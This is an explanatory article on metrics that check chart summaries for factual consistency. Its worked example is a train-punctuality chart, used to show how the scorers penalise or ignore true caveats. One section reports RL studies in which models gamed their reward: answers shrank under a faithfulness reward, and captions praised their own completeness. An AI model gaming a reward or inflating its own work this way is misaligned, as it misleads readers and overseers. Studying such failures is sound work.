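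| The size or steadiness of a change | Magnitude | Stability, 4 | Proportion perception, 9.1%; stability, 1.5% |
| Content that is not on the chart | Out-of-context | – | Junk description, 12.1% (also covers vague statements) |
| Incoherent text | Nonsense | Nonsensical, 20 | – |
| Grammar | Grammatical | – | – |
| Repeated statements | – | Repetition, 117 | – |
| Data left out | – | – | Detail omission, 22.1% |
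| A caveat left out | – | – | – |

VisText's repetition code applies even to true statements, so an error list can include more than false statements. ChartInsighter also includes detail omission, which ties with trend direction as its most common error type. It applies when a summary describes the overall trend but omits key fluctuations and turning points, or covers one line on the chart and leaves out the others. Annotators can evidently mark omissions if they have a category for them.

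However, this category concerns data. An annotator might apply it to Summary A because A skips the step from 90% to 92%. The corrected summary would add that punctuality rose most between 2018 and 2022, but could still omit the three missing years and the new definition. The error list in *ChartCap* (2025) has a similar limit. In 100 captions from several models, the most common errors were wrong maxima or minima (20%), invented details about axes (13%) and omitted data series (7%).

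### "Sharply" on a truncated axis

Suppose a summary of the train chart begins, "Punctuality rose sharply." Punctuality rose by only four percentage points in eight years, so "sharply" hardly fits the data, although the last bar is five times as tall as the first. Huang and colleagues define a magnitude error as a description that is "unfaithful to the chart", and they asked annotators to compare each caption with the chart. An annotator who takes this literally could accept "sharply" and mark "slightly" as the error, which would favor summaries that repeat the chart's exaggeration.

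People do seem to choose words according to how steeply a line is drawn. Bromley and Setlur (2023), in *What Is the Difference Between a Mountain and a Molehill?*, asked 67 people to attach words to parts of 16 line charts. They randomly assigned the axis ranges and the titles, whose topics ranged from mortgage rates to the number of wineries, and calculated the average drawn slope for each word. The words formed an orderly scale, with "soaring" steeper than "taking off". Combinations of words were more precise. "Taking off" had an average slope of 0.7 when used with "gradual" and 2.7 when used with "quick".

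In that study, a gentle rise had a slope of 0.5 and a steep one a slope of 3. If a line on an axis from 88 to 94 had a slope of 3, redrawing the same data at the same size on an axis from 0 to 94 would reduce the slope to about 0.19, and few people would call that line sharp. Bromley and Setlur did not test whether readers choose milder words once they notice a truncated axis, and they showed participants lines rather than bars.

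ChartInsighter's proportion perception error instead applies when a summary calls a change "significant" although other changes on the chart are much larger. "Punctuality jumped between 2018 and 2022" would not count as this error, because two points is the largest step on the train chart. That step is also the least reliable, since it spans both the missing years and the change in definition.

Telling annotators to judge by the data alone would not settle every case, because the same change is both a small rise in punctual trains and a large fall in late ones. A summary that gives numbers without adjectives, as A does, has no magnitude error by any standard.

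### Caveats from outside the chart

An out-of-context error is information that does not appear in the chart. Summary B's caveat about the axis is not an error of this kind, because readers can see 88% on the axis. A strict annotator could mark the caveat about 2019 to 2021 as one, because those years appear nowhere on the chart.

An annotator who can't see the footnote would mark the caveat about the new definition as an out-of-context error, even though it is true and important. This can happen when a website prints the footnote as text below the image and a dataset keeps only the image. Something similar could happen in the VisText half of the study, because the redrawn charts probably lack any notes from the original pages. Annotators would then have marked an error when a system correctly mentioned a changed definition.

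Other caveats were never on the chart. Suppose the railway's annual report states that cancelled trains do not count as late, and that cancellations doubled between 2016 and 2024. Omitting this would not count as misleading omission here, because neither the chart nor its notes disclose it. Including it would give readers a good reason to doubt the improvement, but an annotator would have to mark the caveat out-of-context, just like an invented explanation for the rise.

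The rule is defensible, because someone who has only the chart can't tell a real caveat from an invented one. But the mark means only that the chart doesn't support the statement, which may still be true, and an overall error rate counts unsupported and false statements together. A developer who used that rate to improve a summary would delete the sentence about cancelled trains.

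## ChartVE: a model that checks each sentence against the chart image

Huang and colleagues built ChartVE to decide automatically whether a chart supports a sentence, a judgment their seven crowdworkers had made by hand. VE stands for visual entailment. ChartVE is a reference-free metric because it needs only the chart image and the sentence.

### From a yes/no question to a caption score

ChartVE is a fine-tuned version of UniChart, one of the small chart models whose captions the crowdworkers checked. For each sentence of a caption, Huang and colleagues give the model the image and the question "Does the image entail this statement:", followed by the sentence. A model like UniChart writes by giving every possible next word a raw score. Huang and colleagues take only the raw scores for "yes" and "no", here *y* and *n*, and convert them to a number between 0 and 1 with a function called softmax:

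*s*(*E*, *c*) = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

*E* is the chart and *c* is the sentence. The sentence scores 0.5 when *y* and *n* are equal, and 0.88 when *y* is larger by 2. The formula has no third option for "cannot tell", even when the answer depends on a footnote too small for the model to read.

A caption *C* gets the score of its worst sentence:

*S*(*E*, *C*) = the minimum of *s*(*E*, *c*) over all sentences *c* in *C*

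Taking the minimum follows the rule used for the human annotations, in which a caption is factual only if all its sentences are. The model receives each sentence alone, which could already cause trouble with Summary A, because the "it" in "It fell in no year shown" is unclear without the previous sentence.

### About 595,000 examples, none of an omission

No dataset of chart sentences labelled true or false was large enough to train such a model, so Huang and colleagues made one from existing resources. It has more than 595,000 examples, of which about 522,000 are for training and the rest for validation and testing. The table shows their methods for making examples applied to the train chart.

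| Label | Recipe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Turn a question about a chart and its answer into a statement | "The year with the highest value is 2024." |
| Yes | Take a sentence from an existing caption of the chart | "Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024." |
| No | Swap a value or label for another from the same column of the data table | "Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 90% in 2024." |
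| No | Replace a trend word with its opposite | "Punctuality fell from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024." |
| No | Take a caption sentence from a different chart | "Asian turnout reached a record low in 2014." |

The questions come from two collections of chart questions, ChartQA and PlotQA, and the captions come from VisText and Chart-to-Text. Some of the "yes" labels are probably wrong, because ChartVE was trained to answer "yes" to unsupported sentences like those that Krichene and colleagues' raters found in Statista's references. The rules for creating "no" examples also don't cover magnitude errors, one of CHOCOLATE's error types, such as changing "slightly" to "sharply".

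The training examples also cover caveats poorly. "The axis starts at 88%, not zero" contains no value from the train chart's table and no trend word, so the first two recipes for "no" can't produce a false version of it. The same is true of "The years 2019 to 2021 are missing." ChartVE could therefore learn to tell 93% from 90%, but it would get little practice in telling a correct statement about an axis from a nearly correct one.

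A more basic limit is that ChartVE receives one chart and one sentence at a time, both in training and in use. Omission is a property of the whole summary, which the model never receives. If Huang and colleagues had added Summary A to the training data, it would have become three examples, all labelled "yes".

### Why Summary B can never outscore Summary A

Better training would not solve this, because the problem lies in the formula. The proof takes four steps:

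1. The model scores each sentence without the others. A sentence's score therefore stays the same whatever else the summary contains.
2. Let *m* be the lowest sentence score in a summary. Every sentence scores at least *m*. After someone removes a sentence, those that remain still score at least *m*, so the summary's score can't fall.
3. Now add a sentence with score *t*. The new minimum is the smaller of *m* and *t*, so the summary's score can't rise.
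4. Summary B is Summary A plus three sentences. By step 3, its score is at most equal to A's.

The following sentence scores are invented to illustrate this and do not come from running ChartVE.

| Sentence | In | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024. | A and B | 0.93 |
| It fell in no year shown. | A and B | 0.84 |
| The best of these years was 2024. | A and B | 0.95 |
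| The axis starts at 88%, not zero. | B | 0.90 |
| The years 2019 to 2021 are missing. | B | 0.35 |
| In 2022, the definition of "on time" changed from up to 5 minutes late to up to 10. | B | 0.60 |

Summary A scores 0.84 and Summary B scores 0.35. Deleting the caveat about the missing years raises B to 0.60, and then also deleting the one about the definition raises it to 0.84. Keeping the axis caveat doesn't change B's score, because it isn't the lowest-scoring sentence. Even if all three caveats scored 0.99, B would only tie with A.

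The same reasoning applies to A. Without "It fell in no year shown", A would score 0.93. The highest score any selection of these sentences can reach is 0.95, for the single sentence "The best of these years was 2024."

A stricter checker would not reverse the order. Suppose it took the footnote into account and gave "Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024" a score of 0.1, because the two percentages measure different things. Summary A would then score at most 0.1, as it perhaps should. But so would B, because it contains the same sentence, even though it mentions the new definition two lines later.

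Some metrics average the sentence scores instead of taking the minimum. Adding a sentence can raise the average, but an average treats a caveat like any other sentence with the same score. Suppose a writer replaces B's three caveats with "The chart has six bars", "The first bar is for 2016" and "The last bar is for 2024", and each happens to get the same score as the caveat it replaces. Any formula that uses only the sentence scores, whether it takes a minimum, an average or a count of errors, then gives both versions the same result. To penalize the omission, a metric needs information about what the summary should have contained.

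### The remedy of minimal edits

Huang and colleagues recognized part of this problem. In their caption-correction task, a program must make as few edits as possible, so that it can't reach zero errors by deleting every word. They measure the edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

This discourages adding caveats as much as it discourages deletion. Turning Summary A into Summary B takes 154 character insertions, including spaces. Huang and colleagues' own correction system averaged 72 edits on captions by GPT-4V and Bard. When Bard corrected the same captions, it averaged 128, which Huang and colleagues criticise as excessive rewriting. The task definition is stricter still, since a program must return a caption unchanged if it is already faithful to the chart, and so should return Summary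 A as it is.

### How well ChartVE agreed with the annotators

Huang and colleagues tested ChartVE on the three parts of CHOCOLATE, which they split by the kind of system that wrote the captions. The table gives Kendall's tau, which compares how a metric and the annotators order pairs of captions. Tau is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. AUC, in brackets, is the probability that a metric scores a factual caption above a non-factual one, where guessing gives 0.5.

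| Who wrote the captions | ChartVE | GPT-4V as judge | Bard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V and Bard | **0.178** (0.646) | 0.157 (0.638) | −0.014 (0.488) |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 0.091 (0.595) | **0.205** (0.738) | 0.105 (0.617) |
| ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart | 0.215 (0.676) | 0.215 (0.678) | **0.291** (0.743) |

ChartVE scored highest only on the captions written by GPT-4V and Bard. On DePlot + GPT-4's captions, it trailed both GPT-4V and Bard as judges, GPT-4V by a wide margin. On the captions written by small models, it matched GPT-4V but trailed Bard. It still scored higher on all three sets of captions than LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model 64 times as large.

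Tau understates how well a graded score like ChartVE's performs. The annotators label each caption either factual or not, so most pairs of captions are tied and a graded score can't reach 1. With the usual correction for ties, and given the numbers of factual and non-factual captions in each part, even a perfect ranking would get only about 0.55, 0.49 and 0.55. A yes/no verdict like the two judges' can reach 1, so AUC gives a fairer comparison. It leaves the order in each row almost unchanged, but shows that ChartVE was slightly better than guessing in all three parts.

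Huang and colleagues suspect that ChartVE did poorly on the DePlot captions because GPT-4, working from a table, used words such as "columns" and "entries" that the training data lacked. If so, ChartVE may also give low scores to true caveats, since few training sentences can have been about missing years or changed definitions. A low score for one such sentence lowers the score of the whole summary.

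All of these models date from 2023, so the comparison is dated. Some later researchers give a general vision-language model the chart and ask it to grade the caption. *Judging the Judges* (2025) tests such judges with prompts that ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a criterion that can be filled in. A developer could choose completeness, which isn't possible with a model trained to answer yes or no about one sentence. But GPT-4V tended to give high scores to its own corrections, and Huang and colleagues advise against using it to assess them. Other researchers have changed what they measure. *ChartCap* scores a caption by redrawing the chart from it, and in *ChartInsighter* Wang and colleagues report semantic richness and human ratings alongside the hallucination rate.

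### Consistency as one dimension of quality

The ChartVE paper does not claim that the metric measures completeness. It says that earlier chart models had prioritized relevance and fluency over accuracy, and it presents its work as a complement to that emphasis. An accuracy metric isn't defective because it doesn't measure completeness, and a metric that combined the two could hide which one was lacking.

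Researchers who summarize ordinary text also score faithfulness separately from other qualities. *PrefixNLI* (2025) reports faithfulness as the share of a summary's sentences that MiniCheck, a small entailment model, classifies as supported by the source. It reports word overlap and fluency separately. *MaxIM* (2026) has a language model compare two summaries on truthfulness and, independently, on usefulness, which is how much of the information needed for the reader's task they retain. Summaries A and B would tie on truthfulness, but B should be rated more useful for a reader who wants to know whether the trains improved.

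The defence is good enough when a person uses the score for what it measures. An editor who wants to know which sentences of a draft to recheck needs only ChartVE's sentence scores. The defence also works when several systems are compared, if a separate column measures completeness. Relevance and fluency scores can't replace that column, because Summary A is relevant and reads well even though it is incomplete.

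A developer may know that consistency is only one dimension of quality, but that knowledge has no effect when the score alone decides which summary a reader gets. Suppose a program writes ten drafts for the train chart and publishes the one with the highest ChartVE score. A draft that only adds caveats to another draft can at best tie with it. Real drafts differ in other ways too, so a longer one may still win, but each extra sentence gives it another chance to score low.

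### Consistency scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many thousands of times. A model writes several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Small checkers need little enough compute to serve as the reward function.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, using long answers to questions, written from retrieved passages. Their basic reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and then tried two common safeguards. One penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour (a KL penalty), and the other for copying from the passages.

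| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

With the reward alone, the score became almost perfect, but the answers shrank by four-fifths and contained fewer of the expected facts, as measured by exact match. The penalties mostly replaced this problem with others. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it. For a chart, the equivalent would be a sentence that the title alone supports, such as "The chart shows the punctuality of trains".

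Pham and colleagues' solution credits a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. At the median of their tests, this produced 46% more supported sentences written by the model and lowered the error rate of the sentences it wrote by 38%. This kind of reward would credit Summary B for its caveats, but it would give the same credit to any other supported sentence that met the conditions. It therefore encourages saying more, but not adding caveats in particular.

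Training on precision doesn't always shorten the text. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that rewarding factual precision alone teaches a model to give shorter and less detailed answers. But in their own comparison, the model trained on precision alone gave 30.0 supported facts per answer, up from 23.5 before. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point to the formula, which divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims plus one. The added one prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. If each sentence counts as one claim, Summary A gets 3/4 and Summary B gets 6/7.

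B wins here, but A would also win if it had three sentences about the number and order of the bars. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. When a model in an early experiment was asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and then gave correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail raised supported facts to 38.3 per answer, but a judge preferred the result to the untrained model's answer only 36.9% of the time. Replacing that reward with one for relevance raised the share to 54.4%. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model by this method, with the relevance reward but only a tenth of the original training, and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. The number of supported claims fell slightly, so the gain in detail may depend on longer training.

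*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a detector of unsupported content to build pairs of better and worse summaries, then trains a model to prefer the better ones. This cut the number of detected hallucinations by about 48%, to 15. A version that used a detector's feedback directly left more (22), but people rated its summaries highest on every measure of quality.

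Researchers who train models to caption pictures and videos now often reward completeness as well as correctness. *BalCapRL* (2026) adds a reward for the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers, and *CCCaption* (2026) scores completeness and correctness separately. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards for precision (correctness) and recall (completeness). On one test set, training on precision alone gave a precision of 43.1 and a recall of 34.6, while training on recall alone gave a precision of 36.4 and a recall of 39.9. This effect is much milder than the collapse in Pham and colleagues' experiment, so a precision reward does not always cause such a collapse. For the train chart, a recall reward would help only if the list of required content included the caveats.

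*Chart-RL* (2026) and *BigCharts-R1* (2025) reward models for answering questions about charts correctly, not for summarizing them. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does train a model to write captions for line charts. One of its rewards is a grade from a language model, a broader judgment than ChartVE's yes or no. After training, the captions covered much less of the reference captions' content. The share of references they implied fell from 0.352 to 0.033 on one test set and from 0.296 to 0.118 on another. Much of one printed example praises the caption itself, including the claim that "all details are precise and complete".

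Zhang and colleagues prefer a reward based on whether a second model can use the caption to pick the right series of numbers out of four similar ones, rather than on a grade. The caption must therefore describe what sets its series apart. This raised the same two shares to 0.611 and 0.400. But it would not teach a model to write Summary B. The second model sees only the numbers, not the chart, so a sentence about where the axis starts or how the railway defines "on time" does not help it choose. Zhang and colleagues warn that the captions may omit relevant events and that readers should check them against the data before making important decisions.

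## ChaTS-Critic: checking sentences against a table read from the chart

ChaTS-Critic, a reference-free metric by Krichene and colleagues, also judges a summary one sentence at a time. One model converts the chart image into a data table, a step known as de-rendering. A language model then decides whether the table supports each sentence, without seeing the chart itself. Krichene's team also tried models that worked directly from the image, but the version with the table performed best.

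### From image to table to verdict

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) trained the first model, DePlot, on about 516,000 pairs of charts and tables. Most of the charts came from synthetic collections, and the rest from four websites, including Statista and Pew. DePlot writes a table as plain text, with a vertical bar between cells and a new line for each row. A perfect table for the train chart would have two columns, for the year and the percentage, and six rows.

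The second model, PaLM-2 in the main experiments, receives two worked examples containing about 18 claims in total, followed by the chart's title, the table and one sentence to check. It writes out its reasoning and ends with "true" or "false". It does this eight times, with some randomness, and the sentence's score *f*(*s*) is the share of "true" verdicts. The threshold for counting a sentence as supported is 0.75, so seven "true" verdicts are enough and five are too few. Six give a score of exactly 0.75, which counts as supported under the paper's formula but not under its explanation of the formula.

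The score of a summary *S* is the share of its sentences that pass:

*F*(*S*) = sentences kept ÷ all sentences

The worked examples given to the critic also contain mistakes. One correctly ranks Portland and St. Paul as having the most community gardens per resident, with Washington behind them, but then labels as true a claim that all three have the most. Another states that 2,706,071 is roughly 2.7 million, but labels a claim with that rounded figure as false. The critic did well despite these errors.

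### What reaches the critic

| On the train chart | In the critic's input? |
|---|---|
| Title | Yes |
| Years and percentages | Yes, as DePlot reads them |
| Names of the axes | Usually, as column headings |
| Axis from 88 to 94 | No |
| Type of scale, such as linear or logarithmic | No |
| Even spacing of the bars | No |
| Missing years | Only as a jump from the 2018 row to the 2022 row |
| Footnote about the 10-minute limit | No |

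These losses result from the table format. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DePlot ignores layout, including the colour and orientation of the elements. They score its tables with RMS, which treats a table as a collection of entries, each with a row heading, a column heading and a value. An 88% baseline is not an entry, so reporting it would not improve DePlot's score. Converting a chart to a table therefore removes both the distortion of a truncated axis and the evidence for a caveat about it.

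On ten charts from a source outside the training data, adjacent text such as references to external sources could distract DePlot, and cropping the image first helped. Cropping the train chart this way would improve the reading of the bars but remove the footnote.

Gaps in the data can also disappear from the table. In one of Liu and colleagues' failure cases, the dots on a line chart did not line up with the labelled years, and DePlot output estimated values for the labels instead of using the dots. Suppose the railway had drawn a line from 2018 to 2022 over an axis that labelled every year. DePlot might then output 91% for 2020, a year with no data, and the table would contradict a true caveat about missing years.

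Krichene and colleagues give a real example of an error caused by a missing definition. A Portuguese chart shows, by level of education, the percentage of recent mothers who had received at least three doses of an antimalarial drug, one or more of them at an antenatal visit. The subtitle explains this, but DePlot's table left it out. The resulting summary states that "the percentage of women with a secondary or higher education is 26%", so it reports a figure for drug coverage as one for educational attainment. The critic had the same kind of table to check the summary against, and nothing in that table could show that the number, though correct, measured something else.

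### How the vertical axis affects the table

Even the numbers in the table may be wrong. A manual check of 50 charts in *ClimateViz* (2025) found DePlot reliable on line and bar charts but weaker on pie charts, maps and scatter plots, often because of overlapping text or small type. DePlot's RMS score was 94.2 out of 100 on held-out test charts from PlotQA, one of the collections used to train it.

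RMS penalizes small errors only lightly on a chart like the railway's, because it divides each error by the true value. If DePlot read all six bars as 91%, the table would show no rise. But the errors would be one or two percentage points, or 1.5% of the true values on average, so with correct headings the table would still score about 98.5.

Song, Efat and Tavanapong object to RMS for this reason in *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (2026) and measure errors against the axis instead. They divide each error by a fifth of the distance between adjacent labelled ticks and count a result of 1 or more as a complete miss. If the railway labelled its axis at 88, 90, 92 and 94, an error of 0.4 percentage points would be a complete miss, and the table with 91% in every row would score 0.

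They used this measure to test six models on 7,140 synthetic charts, changing one property of the vertical axis at a time. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the conditions.

| Model | Axis from zero, six labelled ticks | Axis starting above zero | Only three labelled ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePlot | 45.5 | 46.8 | 27.9 |
| ChartGemma | 19.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| TinyChart | 72.6 | 25.2 | 33.2 |
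| Pixtral 12B | 67.9 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.0 | 80.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 10.4 | 6.5 |

DePlot read charts with a raised axis about as well as the other charts, while TinyChart lost almost two-thirds of its score. Every model scored lower when the axis had fewer ticks. DePlot scored lowest, at 9.1, when the axis ran to twice the necessary height and squeezed the data into the lower half of the chart. It also scored poorly (21.6) when the labels used abbreviations such as "7M".

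So a truncated axis doesn't necessarily spoil DePlot's numbers. But Song and colleagues tested only mild truncation. They raised the start of the axis by three tick intervals, whereas the train chart, with a label every two points, starts 44 intervals above zero. The overall scores are low partly because the charts included values of up to 16 digits. For two-digit values on an axis from zero, DePlot's average error was 0.58 of the limit, which would be about 0.23 percentage points on the train chart.

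That is small, but it could matter to Summary A. Punctuality was 90% in both 2017 and 2018. If DePlot read 90.2 and 89.9, the table would show a fall, and the critic would have to reject "It fell in no year shown". Printing the values above the bars or rounding DePlot's readings to whole numbers would prevent this.

### The score for the train chart

The scores below are calculated from the published formula, not by running the program. They assume that DePlot reads all six values correctly and that the language model reasons without mistakes.

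The table supports each of Summary A's three sentences, so A scores 3/3, or 1. Summary B contains the same sentences and three caveats:

- "The axis starts at 88%, not zero" has no support, because the table has no axis.
- "In 2022, the definition of 'on time' changed" has none either. One of the critic's worked examples concerns a sentence about what "community garden" can mean. The model answer is that the statistics don't mention the definition, and "therefore, the claim is false".
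- "The years 2019 to 2021 are missing" could go either way. The rows jump from 2018 to 2022, which a careful model could accept as proof. A model that follows the community garden example may reply that the table doesn't mention those years.

B therefore scores 3/6 if the critic confirms no caveat and 4/6 if it confirms the gap.

Unlike ChartVE's minimum, this score can rise when a writer adds a sentence. If two of a summary's three sentences are supported, adding another supported sentence, even a trivial one, raises the score from 0.67 to 0.75. But a caveat that the table can't confirm always lowers a score above zero, because it counts as a sentence but not as a supported one. A perfectly recognised caveat doesn't lower a ChartVE score, whereas ChaTS-Critic can penalize two of the three caveats even when it makes no reasoning errors.

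### ChaTS-Pi and the deletion of caveats

Krichene and colleagues use the critic to improve summaries as well as to score them. Their pipeline, ChaTS-Pi, has four steps:

1. A model writes ten candidate summaries of the chart.
2. ChaTS-Critic checks every sentence, and the pipeline deletes those without support.
3. Each candidate receives the share of its original sentences that survived.
4. The pipeline returns the candidate with the highest share, without its deleted sentences.

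The third step favours summaries that needed little cutting, since deletions can leave a text disjointed.

The pipeline reduces errors. Raters found that the chart supported 75.5% of the sentences in PaLM-2's ordinary summaries. Deleting the sentences that the critic rejected raised this to 85.2%. Choosing the best of ten candidates without deleting anything gave 89.4%, and doing both gave 92.7%.

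The following four candidates for the train chart show what the same procedure does to caveats.

| Candidate | Sentences kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Summary A with "It rose every year" as its second sentence | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Summary B, if the critic confirms the gap | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Summary B, if it confirms no caveat | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

ChaTS-Pi would return A. If A were not among the candidates, it could prefer the candidate with a false sentence to B, which has none, although it would delete that sentence before anyone read it. Even if all ten candidates were copies of B, ChaTS-Pi would remove the caveats about the axis and the definition, in the worst case leaving exactly the text of A. By contrast, a low score from ChartVE only discourages the publication of a caveat.

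This probably happened rarely in the original experiments, because the writers had few caveats to include. PaLM-2 also worked from a title and a table. Its instructions were to cover minima, maxima, trends and comparisons in at most five sentences, and to refer only to visible data points. Summary B would exceed the length limit because it has six sentences.

The danger grows when the summarization model can see the chart. Krichene and colleagues built a model that takes both the image and the table, so that it could pick up visual aspects that DePlot ignores. They then ran its summaries through ChaTS-Pi, whose critic has only the table to check them against. A vision-language model today may well notice where an axis starts and mention it. If a developer adds this kind of filter to make summaries safer, the sentences most at risk of being removed are those the model needed the image to write.

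### What the human raters judged

The evaluation used the same 60 Statista charts and ten volunteers as the comparison with BLEU and BLEURT. In a trial round, pairs of raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, on the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa reported for CHOCOLATE. The main study had only one rater per summary, so it has no measure of agreement between raters.

Krichene and colleagues compared the critic with a baseline that keeps every sentence, so the baseline's accuracy is the share of sentences that are supported. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The correlation is between the critic's verdicts and the raters'.

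| Summaries rated | Accuracy, every sentence kept | Accuracy, ChaTS-Critic | AUC, ChaTS-Critic | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statista's references | 60.0% | 82.0% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Written by PaLM-2 | 75.5% | 81.2% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Best of ten, chosen with the original table | 83.3% | 84.5% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Best of ten, chosen with DePlot's table | 89.4% | 92.4% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The gain in accuracy is large for the reference summaries, which contain much outside information, and small where most sentences were already sound. Both models matter, but the language model seems to matter more. Replacing the large PaLM-2 with a small one cut accuracy on the references from 82.0% to 70.7%. Giving the critic the original data tables instead of DePlot's left accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.3%.

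The published rates imply that the critic correctly rejected 33 of PaLM-2's 64 unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected 18 of its 197 supported ones. It therefore removed about one good sentence for every two bad ones. Krichene and colleagues observe that the critic favours simple sentences over those that combine several statistics. They do not report whether any of the 18 wrongly rejected sentences was a caveat.

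A rater who looked at the train chart and its footnote would presumably mark all six of B's sentences as supported, so the critic's two or three rejections would count as errors. But an evaluation can reveal such errors only if the summaries contain caveats, and those from Statista and PaLM-2 would rarely include any.

The raters also judged relevance, marking whether each sentence "highlights an important insight from the chart", such as a minimum, maximum, average or comparison. The relevance score is the percentage of a summary's sentences that are relevant, which is another form of precision. It doesn't measure completeness, because nobody asked the raters what else the summary should have contained.

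It could even penalize caveats. A rater who kept to the examples might judge all three of A's sentences relevant but none of B's additions, and so score A 100% and B 50%. The guidelines don't rule out a more generous rater counting a changed definition as an important insight, which would give both summaries 100%.

The pipeline made summaries less relevant. Raters found 69.0% of the sentences in PaLM-2's ordinary summaries relevant, compared with 58.9% in the highest-scoring candidates and 57.1% after deletion. Selecting for sentences that are easy to confirm from a table seems to have produced blander summaries.

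### Giving the critic more than a table

One remedy would be to separate sentences that the table contradicts from sentences that it doesn't cover, since ChaTS-Critic labels both false. For example, a table that gives 93% for 2024 contradicts a sentence that gives 90%, but it can neither confirm nor refute a sentence about the definition of "on time". A pipeline that deleted only contradicted sentences would keep B's caveats, but it would also keep invented explanations for the rise, which the critic was built to catch.

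Supplying the missing evidence would avoid this trade-off. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, retrained DePlot to list the label and relative position of every tick instead of the data. For the train chart, the list would amount to this:

| Axis | Labels | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2016, 2017, 2018, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Vertical | 88, 90, 92, 94 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

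A critic with this list could confirm that the axis starts at 88% and that a four-year gap takes up the same space as a single year. But an accurate list is hard to get. Tonglet and Zimny's team fed the retrained model's output to a program that uses fixed rules to find misleading design. The program named the flaw correctly in 47.6% of the misleading synthetic charts, close to the 51.4% it reached with the true axis data, but in only 6.6% of the misleading real charts.

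General vision-language models may be better at this. In the earlier work on protecting such models from misleading charts, Tonglet and colleagues asked them to list the axis labels. In a manual check, these lists were accurate more often than the data tables. Adding the lists did not significantly improve the models' answers to questions about the charts, because the models still had to combine the labels with a distorted picture. Checking whether an axis starts at 88% is easier.

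The footnote would have to come from text recognition or the web page. With both the axis list and the footnote, the critic could confirm all six sentences of Summary B, which would score 6/6 and keep its caveats. Summary A would still score 3/3, so the scores would give ChaTS-Pi no basis for choosing B over A.

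## The Visual Consistency Score: redrawing the chart from its caption

In *ChartCap*, Lim, Ahn and Kim use the chart itself as the standard for what a caption should contain. A language model redraws the chart from its caption alone, and a program measures how closely the result resembles the original. They call this measure the Visual Consistency Score (VCS). The language model never sees the original chart, so it must omit or guess anything the caption leaves out.

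### 565,000 captions written to a schema

Lim and colleagues started with 3.1 million images from existing datasets, including the Knoema part of ChartSumm. They discarded diagrams, images with several charts, and charts outside nine common types. Language models then wrote the captions according to a schema, a list of what a caption should include for each type of chart. A bar chart's caption should give the title, axes, categories, legend and labels, followed by individual values, the highest and lowest values, comparisons and the range of the data. A line chart's caption should also describe a trend.

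The instructions for describing axes cover titles, units, scales and ranges, so the sample caption states that both axes of a line chart run from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was chosen to read the axes and values because it got 94% of such details right in a test on 100 charts, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. The remaining mistakes in the extracted information included misread logarithmic scales.

The schema has no entry for footnotes, missing periods or changed definitions, and captions may include only what is visible in the image. The sample chart's original caption noted that the missing error bars were no larger than the plotted symbols. Lim and colleagues mark this note as extraneous and ask how anyone could know from the image that error bars had been left out. A model that sees only the image could not know this, but the note is a caveat, and the new caption gives the highest and lowest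 points of both lines without it.

A caption in this style for the train chart would give the axis range as 88 to 94 and list the six years, so an attentive reader could notice both the truncated axis and the gap. The new definition of "on time" would appear only if a model treated the footnote as a label.

For the test set, Claude redrew each chart from its caption, and a person judged whether the new chart matched the original. This took about 6 seconds per chart, while comparing a caption directly with its chart took 145. Of 68,000 captions, 56,000 passed this check. A caption could fail because it was wrong, it was too vague, or the code that drew the chart was faulty. One vague caption described three curves only as decreasing, so the redrawn chart lost their shapes. In a trial with 100 pairs, the checkers accepted 90% of the correct captions and none of the incorrect ones, although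 with so few pairs, the true rate of accepting incorrect captions could still be about 3%.

### From caption to code to image

The score automates the same comparison:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the caption into code for Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Its instructions are to include every detail in the caption and to leave out whatever the caption does not describe, instead of making assumptions.
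2. If the code fails, Claude receives the error message and corrects it until it runs.
3. SigLIP2, an image encoder, converts each chart into a list of numbers. A program compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

For *N* charts, with *I*ᵢ as an original and *I*′ᵢ as its redrawn version,

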